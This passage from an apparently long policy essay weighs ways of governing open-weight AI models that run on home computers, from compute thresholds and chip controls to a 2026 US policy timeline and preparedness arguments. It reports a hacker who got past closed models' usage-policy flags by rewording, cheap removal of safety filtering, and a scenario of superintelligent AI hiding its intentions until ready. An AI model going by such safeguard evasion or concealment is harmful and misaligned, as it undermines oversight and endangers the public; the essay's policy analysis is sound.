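A 27B model would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Distillation adds very little computation. If DeepSeek's 800,000 samples came to 4 billion tokens, training a 32B student on them once took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The student gains much of the teacher's reasoning ability, but the computation used to produce the teacher doesn't count toward the student's total. In this case, even the teacher's basic training fell below the threshold.

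A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations when the Act became law in mid-2024 would need about 7 × 10²³ by the end of 2026, roughly what Llama 3 8B took. Lowering the threshold that far would cover many harmless models. The Commission can instead designate a smaller model because of its abilities or number of users, which suits small models better but requires someone to notice the danger first.

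Thresholds still make sense for frontier models, where new abilities usually appear first. They have little effect on people who run models at home, because the Act places these duties on whoever supplies a model and exempts purely personal use.

### Limits on releasing weights

A more direct option is to stop developers from publishing dangerous weights. In a July 2024 report ordered by President Biden, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found too little evidence either to justify such restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence on the marginal risks and benefits, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. Tests such as those of GLM-5.3 now supply much of the evidence on hacking that the NTIA lacked, but there is still very little evidence on biology.

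*Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes that a model's degree of openness depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks. Developers could release a harmless model straight to the public, but might release a riskier one to selected partners first or keep it on their own servers. To be useful, the assessment would have to cover what others could turn the model into, since further training alone produced the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

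This could work well against a cautious developer in the same country, but not against copies that are already public. Lambert (2026) argues in *6 months to live for open models* that if only the United States banned a model, criminals could easily get it elsewhere, and only law-abiding Americans would lose it. He thinks only a global agreement could cap what open models can do.

His argument is strongest for small models. Most people need a hosting company to run a model as large as GLM-5.3, and a government can tell hosting companies to stop. A 27B model fits on a cheap memory stick, and enforcing a ban on it would mean searching people's computers.

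### Checks on cloud customers and controls on chips

Governments could make companies that rent out chips verify their customers. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models with worrying abilities. Such checks could expose someone who trains a powerful model or runs a very large one.

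Misusing a small model takes too little computing to stand out. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that restoring the knowledge *Deep Ignorance* filtered out would cost less than $100, far below any reporting threshold meant for large training runs. Checking everyone who rents computing power would catch some misusers, but not those who use stolen accounts, hijacked machines or their own graphics cards.

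Chips could enforce some limits. Servers in known places could check a chip's rough location by timing its replies to their messages. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply means the chip is close. A chip could also stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence code. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad.

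These ideas suit data centres, which hold many expensive chips in a few places. Gaming cards are spread over millions of homes, and the ones already there have no such controls. Restricting what a card may calculate is harder still, because many games now use neural networks to improve their graphics. Nvidia tried a similar restriction in 2021, limiting how fast some gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It soon accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by the following year mining programs could bypass it completely.

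Limits on chip sales can still affect home users by slowing the companies whose models they download. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes and requires licences for five more. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

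A rough calculation shows what that would achieve. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the frontier at release, and the lag grows until the next release. If only Moonshot's models counted, the average lag would be 2 + 3 = 5 months with a release every six months, and 2 + 6 = 8 months with one a year. Other developers would probably fill some of the gap, and the controls would not affect models already published. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that such controls can work only at the right chokepoints.

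### Restricting research on efficiency

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to stop anyone from building an AI far more capable than humans. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require supervision of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries would also have to monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

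Home users would be far below these limits. It would take about 75 RTX 5090s to match 16 H100s on ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, and a single RTX 5090 at full speed would need a year and a half to perform 10²² operations. But the limits would offer less protection as training became more efficient. At Ho and colleagues' rate, in five years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 180 times as much computing today.

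The draft therefore also restricts research that makes AI more capable or more efficient, including ways to train it on consumer hardware. This is the most consistent answer to the problem of home hardware, because it is meant to keep models with dangerous abilities from ever fitting on it. If MIRI is right that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, even very large sacrifices could be justified.

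There are strong objections, however. Efficiency research also makes AI cheaper, reduces its energy use and lets people keep their data at home. It is hard to define, since a better optimiser or a cleaner dataset can serve almost any purpose. Much of it, like GPTQ or the volunteers' work on llama.cpp, needs little equipment, so policing it would mean watching researchers and their conversations, not just data centres. A ban would also leave every published method in circulation.

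The research ban may also be less necessary than it looks. If future improvements help more at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found most past ones did, a cap on training would make them harder to discover and less useful. But the cap wouldn't slow the development of methods for compressing finished models, which matter most to home users.

A milder idea has far more support in the industry. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter signed by 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The passage Willison quotes doesn't mention a ban on efficiency research.

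### The American debate in 2026

The US government began with closed models. On June 2, President Trump signed an order that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). In July, Lambert expected that the government would next ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model clearly more capable than GPT-5.5 or GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 appeared a few days later, and the marketing news site PPC Land describes reports that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Uren, Beijing was considering export restrictions. Those restrictions could affect home users more, since Alibaba makes many of the best models for gaming cards.

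On July 24, a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), an open letter against restrictions. It had more than 270 signatories by August 3. The letter says open weights lower costs, increase competition and let outsiders find flaws. It admits that developers lose control of published weights, but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see. It also defends ordinary distillation and asks for targeted legal action against unlawful copying.

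Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei denied ever advocating a ban. In its statement, Anthropic instead calls for keeping powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and safety-testing all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei doubts that open models will help defenders as much as attackers in biology. He argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, whereas producing and distributing a defence takes years.

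Each side's position suits its business. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models, while Anthropic makes money from closed ones. Lambert calls Anthropic's campaign against distillation regulatory capture, meaning an attempt to use regulation against competitors. But business interests don't fully explain the split, because OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models and both signed the letter.

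In August, the White House settled on a testing framework that exempts American open-weight models. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the tests are voluntary and cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open-weight models may face review later if their abilities increase sharply. The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because a developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model after release. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since the United States wants its own alternatives to Chinese open-weight models.

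*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. A second executive order and an agreement with the industry had followed on September 29. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented them as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them. A White House list of 15 technologies critical to national security does not include open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026).

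The ban that Lambert feared had not come by autumn, even though GLM-5.3 was clearly better at hacking than the models he had named. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) found in mid-October that the government had not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation. The government was instead relying on bans on government purchases and on competition from American models, while companies strengthened their defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

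By December, the pressure had moved to the chips and model output that Chinese developers need for their next models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the U.S. government and American AI companies cutting off both at the same time. These measures may delay the next generation of open-weight models, but they don't restrict what Americans can run at home.

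### Using the lag to prepare

If dangerous abilities will reach home computers anyway, governments can use the time before they arrive to reduce the damage. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this period an adaptation buffer. Defenders get the strongest closed models first, use them to find flaws, and fix as many as possible before open-weight models catch up.

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argues that governments should prepare for a world where everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. His main example is a careless hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from two closed models. The hacker claimed to be testing the companies' security with permission. In over 1,000 sessions, the models flagged only ten violations of their usage policies, and the hacker got around each flag by rewording. Uren thinks a local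 Qwen 3.6 could now provide the same help. That is plausible but untested, and a closed model's provider could at least have banned the hacker's account.

The Stimson Center also favours stronger defences over limits on access, but notes that the systems for fixing software already have trouble keeping up with the number of reported flaws. According to Uren, the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days in July. Meanwhile, the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the main federal cybersecurity agency's budget for 2027.

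Whether a few months is enough depends on how fast people install fixes. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable machines get a fix in each period shown in the first column. This is the share that would still be vulnerable:

| Time for half to get the fix | After 4 months | After 7 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 3 months | 40% | 20% | 6% |
| 12 months | 79% | 67% | 50% |

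Large open-weight models trail by four to seven months at hacking, which is long enough to patch a web browser that updates itself but much too short to patch old hospital equipment. Models that run on gaming cards take somewhat longer to arrive, so the table's 12-month column may be a better estimate for attackers who use only home hardware. The table also counts from when a fix is ready, but finding and fixing the flaw takes up part of the lag. The lag helps only if defenders get the stronger model and use it, and each new model may reveal flaws that the last one missed.

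Months are clearly not enough to prepare for biological threats. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, yet they took almost a year to reach the public and much longer to reach most of the world. Some preparation could start earlier, such as stockpiling masks, improving ventilation or screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help against any pathogen, whether or not AI was used to make it.

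### Waiting until harm appears

Alexander expects that open-weight models won't be sustainable in the long run, but he opposes working toward a ban now, mainly for political reasons. People resent measures to prevent a disaster that hasn't happened, then demand drastic action as soon as something does. He therefore thinks safety advocates should save their influence for dangers where the first warning would come too late. He includes a takeover by superintelligent AI, because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

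He thinks criminal hacking is different. It might cause billions of dollars in damage, but governments would step in long before the internet collapsed. He expects there to be a warning with bioterrorism too. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. AI will make such attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly, and even two deaths from an AI-assisted anthrax attack would cause a panic.

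He concedes one serious problem. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the time AI can double an attack's deadliness and the time it can multiply it by a thousand. Suppose there is one attempt every two years on average, and this period lasts one year. The chance of no attempt in that year is e^(−0.5), or 61%, so more likely than not, no smaller attack would give warning before a catastrophic one. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well. If they became four times as frequent, the chance would fall to e^(−2), or 14%. He also thinks hacking alone will be enough to make governments act.

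His plan has another weakness when the model runs on someone's own computer. A ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every existing copy in use. The first attacker may also have used the model badly, so the same file could allow a much worse attack later. And investigators might not realise a local model was involved, because no provider would have logs to check. Waiting is therefore a better strategy for closed models, which a government can shut down, than for downloaded ones.

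People may also fail to recognise a warning when it comes. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reports that Boko Haram, a Nigerian jihadist group, already uses AI in combat and daily operations. These uses fall far short of a biological attack, but gradual adoption like this may never produce the single shock that Alexander is counting on.

### Choices that could lead to a major attack

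The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, starts from an imagined attack and examines which mistakes by AI developers, model distributors, and governments could have led to it. There are recent examples for all three groups. Most developers of open-weight models don't report testing what a harmful fine-tuned version could do, Maple AI offers a model whose refusals on hacking have been removed, and the White House exempted open-weight models from its tests.

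The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions. In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper. Casper defines a major event as terrorism that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He expects the main danger to come from biology, chemistry or hacking, and the attackers to use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

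An attack that relied on a well-safeguarded closed model would be evidence against this last prediction. But people will be tempted to call any safeguards poor after they fail, so the test is fair only if someone defines "well-safeguarded" beforehand.
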